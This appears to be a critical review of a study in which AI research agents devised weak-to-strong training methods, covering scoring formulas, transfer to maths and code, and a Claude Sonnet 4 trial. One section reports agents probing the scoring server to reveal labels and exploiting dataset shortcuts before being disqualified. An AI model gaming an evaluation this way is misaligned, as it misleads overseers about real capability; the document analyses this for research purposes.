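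The auxiliary confidence loss, which uses the student's confidence, was not among the four human-tuned methods, though the second of those uses the supervisor's confidence. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the tuning included early stopping or regularization. They describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97. None of the five uses the published confidence loss or early stopping, although some contain related ideas. One trains first on the supervisor's most confident labels and then on all of them at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels change the student less. The agents may have tried confidence losses, since the researchers used "loss function" as a category when sorting the agents' ideas.

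The method with a PGR of 0.93 comes closest to rewarding confidence. It starts with a short round of training on weak labels, giving more weight to those that match an unsupervised truth direction in the student. Then it makes random changes to the student's low-rank weights and moves towards the changes that raise this score:

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) · |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the two replies swap places. The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. Suppose the first reply in the original order is the better one:

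| Student | p₁ | p₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Prefers the worse reply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The score removes one error, a preference for whichever reply comes first. Otherwise, like the confidence loss, it treats a confident wrong preference the same as a confident right one. A student that always preferred the longer reply would score as well as one that always preferred the better reply. The method therefore relies on the earlier steps to teach the student to prefer better replies.

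### Transfer to mathematics and code

The researchers tested transfer by applying two of the agents' methods to new datasets, where the student had to judge whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but failed on code.

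Wen and colleagues think the second method failed because it relied on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code. That fits the confidence-loss benchmarks, where the method seemed to depend on how often the student was right before the loss took effect. So a high PGR on one task doesn't predict much about a task where the student starts out badly.

### What repeated scoring does to a PGR

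The agents had no true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

Suppose 100 training runs are equally good, the test has 1,000 items, and any two runs differ in correctness on about 100 of them. The best run will then score about 1.8 points above the average run by luck alone. If the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds 0.18 to the best PGR without any improvement on new items. Some agents went further and used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, then picked the best seed again.

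Repeated scoring can also reveal the labels, because an agent can change only one answer and see whether the PGR goes up. Some agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Others found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries.

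Luck of the size in the example could not raise PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, and the result of 0.94 on mathematics suggests that the best method has some real value. But 0.97 is the best score from a very long search guided by true labels, so it probably overstates what the same method would achieve on fresh data. It is also hard to compare with the human result, which came from far fewer attempts. Testing on similar data from another source is not a sufficient safeguard, because some of the shortcuts worked there too.

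Agreement among the nine agents also does not amount to nine independent checks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that research agents share weights, training and data, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated, and that optimization pressure can make those mistakes harder to spot.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

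Anthropic's summary and the technical write-up disagree about which method was tested in production. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The write-up describes it as the method that estimates how reliable each weak label is and relabels the data accordingly. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. The write-up is more specific and more likely to be right. If it is right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

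Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the base model's own preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. In a simple version of the method, suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and labels reply A as better. If the student gives B a probability of 0.9 before training, combining the two by Bayes' rule leaves A with a probability of 0.21, so the label changes. If the student gives B only 0.6, A has a probability of 0.61 and the label stands. If the student is close to undecided on most pairs, the method is nearly the same as plain training.

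The researchers asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try this.

This single null result rules out little. It comes from one method, one model and one way of asking for the student's opinion, and the write-up gives no supervisor score, strong ceiling or margin of error for the trial. Without the supervisor score and ceiling, we can't convert 0.5 points into PGR. If the two were five points apart, it would be a PGR gain of 0.1, and if they were one point apart, a gain of 0.5. The trial does show that a PGR of 0.78 with small open models doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit in production. It didn't test confidence losses, early stopping or regularization, so it provides no evidence about them.

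Methods found by agents can carry over to larger models in other settings. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public benchmarks can already measure those failures, so the agents did not have to prevent a student from copying a supervisor's mistakes.
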